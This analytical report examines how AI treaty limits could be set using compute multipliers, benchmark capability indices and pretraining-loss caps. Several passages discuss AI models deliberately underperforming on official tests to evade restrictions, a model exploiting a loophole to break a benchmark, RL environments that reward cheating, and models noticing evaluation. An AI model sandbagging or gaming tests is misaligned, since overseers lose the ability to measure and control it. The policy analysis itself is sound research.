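Nesov disagreed in part, because a claim about "most" Claude models allows the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. Copying Fable 5.0 would then still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and a model at the level of Fable 5.2 would take more. If the dangerous abilities appear only in models like these, watching large clusters would still catch them for now. He makes clear that these numbers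 are guesses, and he had just had to revise some of them.

The Gundlach experiments also help the inspectors somewhat, because they show that scale-dependent methods save less in smaller runs. A secret project would use better methods to get by with a smaller run, so the compute needed for a given ability should fall more slowly than a multiplier measured on the largest runs would suggest. In the extended version of Davidson's example, the new recipe needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the old recipe at 10²⁶. Dividing 10²⁶ by 4.6, the new recipe's multiplier at that scale, would give only 2.2 × 10²⁵.

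This delays the problem without removing it. backslashN is right that a fixed cut-off for small clusters becomes less safe each year, but how quickly depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody has measured precisely.

### What two years do to a limit

Suppose a treaty allows training runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, using today's recipe as the reference. In the first year a developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP of actual computing. Two years later the regulator has to divide the limit by the yearly efficiency gain, squared:

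| Efficiency gain per year | Raw compute allowed after two years (FLOP) | H100 chips needed to use it in one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 8,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 900 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 220 |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10²³ | 20 |
| 50 times | 4 × 10²² | 3 |

The last column assumes that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a training run achieves 40% of that. All five rows lie within Ho and colleagues' range, yet the number of chips ranges from enough to fill a large data centre to fewer than the eight in a typical server. Even the three middle rows, which are close to the separate Llama estimates, differ by a factor of 44.

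If negotiators choose 6 and the true figure is 3, developers can use only a quarter of the effective compute the treaty meant to allow. Their governments would complain, probably with good evidence. If the true figure is 20, a training run at the legal limit of 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 1.1 × 10²⁷, eleven times the intended maximum. The companies with evidence of this error would have little reason to disclose it.

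If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the limit after three years is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it improves 20-fold a year, the limit is 1.25 × 10²² FLOP. The gap between the two limits grows from 44-fold after two years to about 300-fold after three. An error in the yearly rate compounds, whereas an error in the potency of CFC-113 stays the same size for as long as it remains in the annex.

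### How precise a weight would have to be

Parties to the ozone treaty have tolerated weights that are wrong by a factor of about 1.5. To keep an AI limit within the same factor of its intended value after two years, negotiators would need to know the yearly rate of algorithmic progress to within a factor of about 1.22, the square root of 1.5. If the best estimate is a factor of 6 per year, the true rate would have to be between 4.9 and 7.3. For a limit that runs for five years without correction, it would have to be between about 5.5 and 6.5.

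Even on a logarithmic scale, the range of 1 to 50 is nearly ten times too wide for the two-year case, and the narrower range of 3 to 20 is almost five times too wide. If the errors were random, shrinking the range tenfold would take about a hundred times as much data, or some 300 model families instead of three. But the errors probably aren't random, since no amount of extra data of the same kind would show whether LLaMA 3.1 is misleading or whether k changes with scale.

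A treaty could avoid some of the compounding of errors by measuring the multiplier again each year instead of fixing a rate in advance. If each year's measurement were off by a factor of 1.5 in an unpredictable direction, the typical error after two years would be about 1.8, compared with 2.25 if both errors went the same way. But public evidence is far from accurate enough to measure even one year's multiplier to within a factor of 1.5. To do that, a regulator would need several sizes of model trained with the same recipe, and the compute used for each, from every major developer, covering the newest recipes at the largest scales. Ho and colleagues had this kind of data only for Llama.

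## Weights taken from benchmark scores, and why they move

A regulator who can't get data on a company's training methods could test the finished model and base the weight on the result. Combining many tests into one score works fairly well. Converting that score into an amount of compute works much less well, because it turns small errors into large ones.

### From test results to one score

Few models take the same set of tests, and 20% on research mathematics may be more impressive than 90% on school arithmetic. Exam boards have a similar problem with students who sat different papers. One solution is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho and colleagues adapted it to AI. Their formula predicts how well a model will do on a benchmark:

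score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. σ is the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the score climbs as capability rises past that point. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, since a model that can answer one can answer most.

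The research group Epoch AI runs an updated version of this model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the benchmarks WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's scale. An AI model at 140 on that scale should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out models with three results or fewer. A computer then searched for the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The fit uses no information about release dates or training compute. It predicts scores well on benchmarks with plenty of data, with an average R² of 0.81 where there are more than 40 results. (R² is the share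 of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 would be perfect.)

### A scale without a zero

Test results alone can't fix the scale. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. So does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that it may revisit these anchors.

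The ratio of two scores therefore means very little. GPT-5's score is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the first scale (2.65 against 1.60) and 1.19 times on the second (150 against 126.2), so weights taken directly from the scores would depend on which anchor the drafters had picked. Ozone-depletion potentials don't have this problem because their zero point, no ozone loss, is a physical fact, even though the choice of CFC-11 as the unit is a convention.

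Differences between scores are more useful, because moving the zero doesn't affect them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 points apart on Ho and colleagues' original scale and 20 points apart on Epoch's ECI, so one point on the original scale equals roughly 24 ECI points.

### From a score to an amount of compute

A regulator could turn the difference between two scores into compute with the relation behind Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress:

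C = k ln(F) + b

As before, k is how fast the score rises with training compute, F. Suppose a developer kept GPT-4's recipe, and so the same b, and trained a larger model to match GPT-5's score. The two scores are 1.05 points apart, so the larger model would need e^(1.05 ÷ k) times GPT-4's compute. This is effective compute again, with GPT-4's recipe as the reference and benchmark scores in place of pretraining loss.

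The answer depends enormously on k:

| Source of k | k | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 models | 0.12 | 6,300 times | 40 million times |
| Average of three LLaMA families | 0.168 | 520 times | 270,000 times |
| LLaMA 2 models | 0.20 | 190 times | 36,000 times |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 120 times | 14,000 times |

The last column is an extrapolation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. That is about as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above GPT-4, so the column squares the figures for the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 figures differ by a factor of 33 for GPT-5 and by more than 1,000 for Fable 5.2. Using every model doesn't settle the question either. Ho and colleagues expect that method to overstate k, because it attributes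 to compute some of the gains from better recipes.

Turning scores into weights also magnifies errors in the scores. With k at 0.168, doubling the compute raises a model's score by 0.12 points, so an error of that size doubles or halves the weight. On Epoch AI's ECI scale, where a point is smaller, each point changes the weight by a factor of about 1.28. To stay within the factor of 1.5 that the ozone treaty has tolerated, an AI regulator would need ECI scores accurate to within about 1.6 points, even if everyone agreed on k. Epoch gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of about five in compute.

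### Why an index is still attractive

The best evidence that the scores are valid is how well they predict results from METR, a group that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a person would need. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their scores and METR's results on about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest. The scores predicted the logarithm of task length with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. A few benchmarks did better than the scores, but none of those had data for more than 13 models.

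That test was fair because METR's measure wasn't among the 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists it as part of the index, so future agreement between the two will be weaker evidence.

An index also captures gains made after pretraining. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base model behind DeepSeek-V3. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, a gap equivalent to about a fivefold increase in compute at the average k. A regulator who looked only at the pretraining run would have seen no difference between the two. Across the industry, Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning.

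Raw compute can also rank models in the wrong order. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute. A FLOP limit would apply to Grok 4 first, although GPT-5 scores slightly higher on the index.

### How far published scores have moved

Each model's score depends on the other models' results, because the fit estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 results from before 2023, GPT-5's score fell from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4's rose from 1.60 to 1.62. These small changes cut the compute ratio between the two models from 520 to about 360, even though none of the added results came from either model.

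Scores in the published index have also changed. Most of the older models appear in both Epoch AI's table of models up to December 2025 and its later table, which runs to August 2026. The leading models' scores changed by less than 1.5 points between the two, though that was enough for GPT-5.2 to overtake Gemini 3 Pro. Weaker models' scores changed more, with LLaMA-7B gaining 4.5 points and Microsoft's small Phi-1.5 gaining 5.8.

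Nobody would build a treaty around Phi-1.5, but the small LLaMA models matter because k comes from comparing models of different sizes within a family:

| Gap in ECI points | Table to December 2025 | Table to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7B to 65B | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| LLaMA 2, 7B to 70B | 19.2 | 15.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1, 8B to 405B | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 | 24.2 | 23.8 |

If each family's k changed in proportion to its gap, the estimate of how many times more compute GPT-5 represents than GPT-4 rose from about 340 to 1,500 for LLaMA and from 190 to 670 for LLaMA 2, but fell from 6,300 to 2,300 for LLaMA 3.1. These figures are rough because Ho and colleagues' values of k come from a separate fit. The change is partly an improvement, since the three estimates now differ by a factor of about 3.5 instead of 33. But a treaty based on the original LLaMA family would have had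 to more than quadruple the weight, even though Meta and OpenAI hadn't changed any of these models. The tables don't show how much of the movement came from new test results and how much from changes in benchmarks or method.

The scores of newer models have changed too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at 166 by 23 October. Two points correspond to a factor of about 1.6 in compute, so this revision alone would have used up all the error that the ozone treaty tolerated.

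### When models outgrow the tests

Epoch AI points out that benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, as the best models come to answer nearly every question correctly. ARC-AGI separates models well when they are rated around 145, but the formula predicts an ARC-AGI score of 99.4% for a model rated 170 and 99.8% for one rated 174. A few stray errors could hide that four-point difference in rating, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in compute.

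Perfect scores are hard to convert into capability estimates, because under the formula no finite capability gives exactly 100%. Epoch recently moved to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model. Barry argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The method can't accept a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch records a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) criticises the index for its sensitivity to this cutoff in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Taken alone, a perfect score on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 178 if it is recorded as 99.9%, but 167 if it is recorded as 99%. The real effect is smaller, because other benchmarks pull the estimate back and Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model. But the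 models most important to a treaty also have the most near-perfect scores.

New benchmarks have the opposite weakness. When almost every model fails a test, its difficulty is hard to estimate from the scores, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

### Which tests count

Ho and colleagues checked their results by dropping random sets of benchmarks 100 times. The best scores rose by a central estimate of 0.54 points a year, and by between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the trials. The overall trend is therefore fairly robust, but a weight has to be right for individual models, whose scores vary by subject. Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 on software engineering. Astra would get the higher weight if negotiators chose mostly mathematical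 tests, and Fable would if they chose mostly programming tests, as both companies would know before the negotiations began.

The general index also leaves out much of what regulators fear. It contains almost no tests of hacking, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to produce a separate cybersecurity score (*Domain-specific ECI*).

A model's weight also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence. Suppose, as a simplification, that Astra's score were the plain average of its 170 on one mathematics benchmark and its 164 on one software benchmark, which is 167. Splitting the mathematics benchmark into two similar halves would raise Astra's score to 168 and its weight by 28%, with no new questions. Epoch already does something similar. Its list counts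 the hardest tier of FrontierMath separately from the other three, and treats ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as two benchmarks.

Specialised models can get very low scores. DeepSeek Coder 33B, built for programming, scores 95.6 on the general index, slightly below LLaMA-7B, a general model with about a fifth as many parameters. A company could exploit this by splitting a dangerous general model into several narrow ones, each with a low weight.

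### Thinking time, leaked questions and deliberate failure

A model's score also depends on how long it can think. Epoch takes the best result for each benchmark across all thinking settings, so the index describes what a model can do at its best setting. GPT-5 mini scored 142.0 at medium effort in one of Epoch's tables and 144.2 at high effort in another. The gap corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in compute, though up to half of it could come from differences between the tables, since GPT-5 nano's score differed by a point between them at the same setting. Using the best result makes sense for judging danger, but as a weight on running time it would count an hour of quick customer replies as heavily as an hour of hard reasoning.

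Training on test questions, or on close imitations, can raise a score without making the model more useful. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing models' scores on recent benchmarks that leading companies had publicly reported with their scores on others that the companies hadn't. Models scored 0.12 points higher on the reported ones. The gap wasn't statistically significant, because random splits of the benchmarks often produced one as large. But 0.12 points is enough to double a weight, so the test was too weak to rule out an effect large enough to matter to a treaty. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively.

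Some tests are faulty. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers and 40% in the fourth, and Epoch rescales the scores to allow for this. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four. Models can also earn scores by exploiting loopholes rather than by using the skill a test is supposed to measure. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch's board game benchmark.

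These problems mostly inflate scores, because companies want to look good. If weighting meant that a high score reduced a company's allowance of computing, the company would instead want its model to do badly in the official tests and well everywhere else. Benchmark questions have a recognisable format, and many are public, so a developer could train a model to spot them and answer them badly. A model might also learn to do this without anyone intending it, if training rewarded it for avoiding restrictions.

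Suppose a model with a capability of 150 deliberately failed a third of the questions it could answer. Under the formula, its ARC-AGI score would fall from 72% to 48%, which would suggest a capability of 145, and its WeirdML score would fall from 59% to 39%, which would suggest 140. Its weight would drop by a factor of between 3.5 and 12, and inspectors could not tell from the scores alone whether the model was underperforming on purpose or was actually weaker. They could compare the scores with its performance on ordinary work, but ordinary work rarely comes with correct answers to grade it against.

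### Possible repairs

A treaty could freeze the index by fixing the list of benchmarks and each one's difficulty and slope, and fitting only the capability of new models. New results could then not change an old model's weight, much as the ozone annex keeps a gas at its listed value. Epoch's scores for mathematics and software already keep the benchmark values fixed. But a frozen test set saturates, and developers have years to train on it. If the parties added harder tests, they would have to fix the difficulty of each one early, when the estimate is probably too high. Later models that did well on the test would then get too much weight.

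Secret questions make it harder to train on the test. Companies already use some private tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide, Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from internal and external benchmarks. Rival states would be unlikely to accept a score from tests they couldn't inspect, and fewer people can catch mistakes in hidden questions. A neutral body could hold the questions, but it would have to run the model on its own machines, because otherwise the developer would see each question as it arrived. Secrecy also does little against a model that recognises the style of a test.

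Ho and colleagues favour using results for individual questions instead of averages, so that an arbitrary split wouldn't change the score. Many benchmarks don't publish that data, and publishing it would make it harder to keep the questions secret. Someone would still have to decide how much each subject counts. If every question counted equally, MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, would far outweigh a benchmark with 200.

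Another option is to give each model several scores, such as one each for mathematics, programming and hacking. This would describe models with uneven abilities better, but the parties would need a rule for combining the scores or a separate limit for each.

None of these repairs fixes k. A regulator can avoid k by using the score only as a threshold, for example by requiring a permit for any model above 160. A three-point error would then mean that some models needed a permit slightly too early or too late, which is tolerable. An index could also warn regulators that progress had sped up. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. However, a threshold can only be applied to a finished model, and it can't be used to add up the compute of different models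 the way ODP-tonnes add up different gases.

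## Pretraining loss as a common limit: the figures developers disclosed in 2026

A benchmark index can rate only a finished model, but developers can measure pretraining loss during training. They normally keep the figures secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested that AI companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they had better ways of supervising the resulting models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with his own company's loss curve and several reasons why such a limit would not be enough.

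### What log-perplexity measures

OpenAI reports its loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If the model gave the last three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 (invented figures), the log-perplexity would be:

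(0.69 + 0.11 + 1.61) ÷ 3 = 0.80

A model that assigned a probability of 100% to every correct token would have a loss of 0. A model with a loss of 0.70 assigns the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 50%.

Pachocki thinks pretraining loss is highly informative about a model's intelligence. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, since a model that predicts text well could also be used to store it in fewer bits. In his view, most other AI techniques only use the intelligence that pretraining produces.

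The link between loss and ability isn't exact, though. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 0.6, so its top choice is always correct. Its log-perplexity is 0.51. A second model gives the right token 0.9 in eight cases out of ten, but in the other two it gives the right token 0.3 and a wrong one a higher probability. The second model makes more mistakes, yet its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.33.

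### Pachocki's limit and his own doubts

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what these capabilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He expects supervision to get harder at the same time, because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki suggests that developers commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross the first until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. More limits would follow, each with its own milestone. He did not name the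 exact loss for the first limit or say who would judge whether a company had reached the milestone. OpenAI employees soon added that this was not yet a specific proposal.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that he names four difficulties himself: companies' figures are hard to compare, loss misses progress made outside pretraining, loss is only distantly related to the tests that developers act on, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

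Because the floor for log-perplexity is unknown, a drop of 0.02 could be a routine upgrade or a very large one. The floor is above zero because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which of two equally good variable names a programmer will choose. Under the scaling-curve formula, with the exponent of 0.1 from the invented reference recipe, getting from 0.70 to 0.68 takes 1.7 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.3, and 9 times as much if it is 0.6.

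A company that learns from a test that its model can write working malware knows what to guard against, but a pretraining loss of 0.69 doesn't give it that information. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart.

### A sudden fall in 2026

OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from its own codebase. In an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

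OpenAI would have taken about 11 months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.02 at the old pace, but would take about seven weeks at the new one. Companies would therefore have little time to agree on a milestone once a model had entered the window.

METR now says the decline became 4 to 10 times faster, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, partly because recent models train on more code and OpenAI tests them on code.

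OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict. That would hide some of the progress between those two models and might make the early part of the curve look too flat. It can't explain a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

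The break may also have a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research arriving together. On this reading, the company fixed its training problems, applied its backlog of improvements and then used chips it already had for several larger runs. The steep line would then be weak evidence about the pace in 2027.

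METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, and that part of the difference may come from Anthropic's steadier progress before then. This gives the catch-up explanation some support, because a company that never stalled would have had less catching up to do.

Capability indices do not show the same break. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at that time. The loss fell sharply in 2026, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own index accelerated to match.

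Techkoll reports that three METR researchers offered a possible reason on 5 December. Their hypothesis is that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which the indices allow. Improvements in that skill could raise scores even if loss barely changes, and the researchers suggest that the balance between skill and loss has varied among OpenAI's models.

### Kaplan's figures

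Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as the basis for a limit is that it does not register reinforcement learning, which takes place afterwards. He compares loss with scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese one, gives the same scores with approximate losses:

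| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss. If a point on Anthropic's index is equivalent to about one point on Epoch's, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 correspond to roughly a 230-fold increase in effective compute at the average k. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal loss, but their scores differ less, at 130, 133 and 140.

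A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. This makes some sense because a limit on loss restricts which base models a company can build on. GPT-4.5 had the better base model, and with o3's reinforcement learning it might well have overtaken o3.

The larger problem is how much capability companies could still add to a base model that meets the limit. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, whose base models anyone can download. He measured each base model's log-perplexity, corrected it for tokenizer differences, and fitted a formula that predicts a reasoning model's score on Epoch's index from that figure and the reasoning model's release date.

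At the same log-perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that gain (95% interval 35 to 75%) would have remained even if log-perplexity had not changed. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.90. The result was about the same whether Ivanov tested the models on code, web pages or a mixture, which makes Ord's concern about testing on code less pressing.

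If the result holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. His data also come from a period without a cap. If pretraining were no longer a way to get ahead, companies would presumably put more effort into everything else, and the remaining progress could be faster than he estimates.

Kaplan thinks this shift would be dangerous as well as likely. Reinforcement learning relies on sets of practice tasks, called environments, and a badly designed one can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit that pushed companies towards reinforcement learning might therefore slow them down but leave them with models that are harder to control. Kaplan concedes that his evidence is preliminary and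 circumstantial, according to oaoage.

### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Someone could surely build a very capable one, but its log-perplexity would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to every token containing that letter.

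That would be obvious, but a milder version could be harder to spot. Suppose one kind of token makes up 1% of the test text and the model usually predicts it with near certainty. The developer trains the model to give it a probability of one in a million instead. Each such token then adds 13.8 to the sum of the logarithms, so the average loss rises by 0.138, which is more than ten months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace. The developer could probably undo the damage with a little extra training after the test.

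Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data and do a short training run of their own to try to bring out hidden abilities. Hard questions would arise even with honest companies. A developer might train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, because that works better. The model could then do worse on ordinary next-token prediction even if no one meant to evade the limit.

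A rule would also have to specify when to measure the loss. If it applied only to the phase called pretraining, a company could stop at the limit, record its loss, and then continue training on ordinary text under another name.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considers perplexity very easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate, but that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be simple. The capability tests in an index have the same weakness, since a model can fail them on purpose. With loss, auditors at least have a full list of probabilities to examine, and they would notice an odd dip on one kind of token if they looked for it.

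### Two companies, two units

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). OpenAI's test set comes from its private code. Routine code is easier to predict than poetry, so a company can have a lower loss simply because its test is easier.

Differences between tokenizers are the other obstacle to a common limit. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit on loss.

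In a hypothetical example, two models that differ only in their tokenizers read the same 1,000-byte file and predict it equally well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250 | 300 |
| Sum of the negative logarithms | 225 | 225 |
| Log-perplexity (per token) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Bits per byte | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The difference of 0.15 equals about a year of OpenAI's recent progress, or nearly seven years at its earlier pace. The last row removes it by dividing the sum by the number of bytes in the file instead of the number of tokens:

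bits per byte = sum of negative logarithms ÷ (0.693 × bytes)

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts the result into bits. The file has the same number of bytes under any tokenizer, so a company gains nothing by choosing a different one. A small discrepancy can remain because a model can produce the same text from more than one sequence of tokens, and testers usually count only one. OpenAI employees said on X that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard, and Ivanov did so for 19 models.

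If every company used the same text, bits per byte would make their losses mostly comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make such a dataset quite easily. The text would have to be new, because a model trained on it would predict it too well. Ivanov used only text published after the training cutoffs of all his models. The rules would also have to fix how much earlier text a model is given before each prediction, because more context usually improves predictions.

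However, a limit set on 2026 text would need converting when the testers switched to 2028 text, much as a limit on effective compute would when the reference recipe changed. The testers could run an older model on both sets and adjust the limit by the difference in loss. But the older model's training data would not cover later events and programming tools, so its loss would be higher on the new text for that reason alone. The adjusted limit would then be too high, and newer models would reach it too early.

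An outside tester would also need the raw model from before reinforcement learning, which leading companies rarely release. If the company ran the test itself, outsiders would have to trust that it had tested the right model. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic's curve includes three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that the public can't use, and that the last had a much lower loss than its predecessors. A limit would matter most for models like these, which are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

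### Better methods that nobody uses yet

A cap on loss would not stop companies from looking for better training methods. Anthropic makes this point, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and it is also one of the main worries of Larsen and colleagues. They expect companies to keep improving their algorithms during a limit, since whoever has the best ones will have an advantage when it ends. Discovered but unused progress would then build up, which Lifland called a "software overhang" when discussing limits on training runs.

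The yearly factor of 2.8 from the 2024 study led by Anson Ho gives a rough idea of how quickly this stock could grow. After two years at that rate, a company could reach the same loss with about an eighth of the compute. If the limit then ended, a run of the original size would have about eight times the effective compute. A rival that stole the methods would need an eighth of the chips to reach the limit. If the limit stayed in place, the company could move the other seven-eighths of its compute to reinforcement learning, where Kaplan fears the effort would go.

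The rate could be much higher. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, possibly as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit. A delay is harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and the limit might stay in place or rise slowly enough to prevent a jump. They add that other proposals also store up progress. A company that had moved its chips from research to serving customers could move them back, and a company forbidden to use its newest model for research could start using it when the waiting period ended. Pachocki's version might store up less progress than a cap on all abilities would, since companies could keep using whatever they discovered about reinforcement learning.

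They think the limit would be good but incomplete. They suspect that today's raw models may already be strong enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the cap. They would be much more enthusiastic if the agreement also restricted research into better pretraining methods, and they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance.

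Stein-Perlman is more critical and thinks a limit on the abilities of new models is the wrong approach, because a single theft of the accumulated methods, by China for example, could end the slowdown. He would rather cap the compute that companies use for research. Such a cap slows discovery, so less unused progress should build up. However, the companies keep their chips and could return to full speed as soon as the cap ended.

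Kaplan wants to track loss alongside a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has already published figures on this speedup in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of research that AI does, the oversight of AI agents and the use of compute. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to check such figures. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan thinks the measurements could support a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under which a company would wait after training a new model before using it to develop a stronger one. Unlike a cap on loss alone, that wait would slow the research as well as the next training run.

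### Loss in place of a multiplier

A loss limit would work like a limit on effective compute, but it would not need a reference recipe. Most errors in effective compute come from converting a loss into the compute an old recipe would have needed. If the treaty states its limit as a loss, the regulator can skip that conversion.

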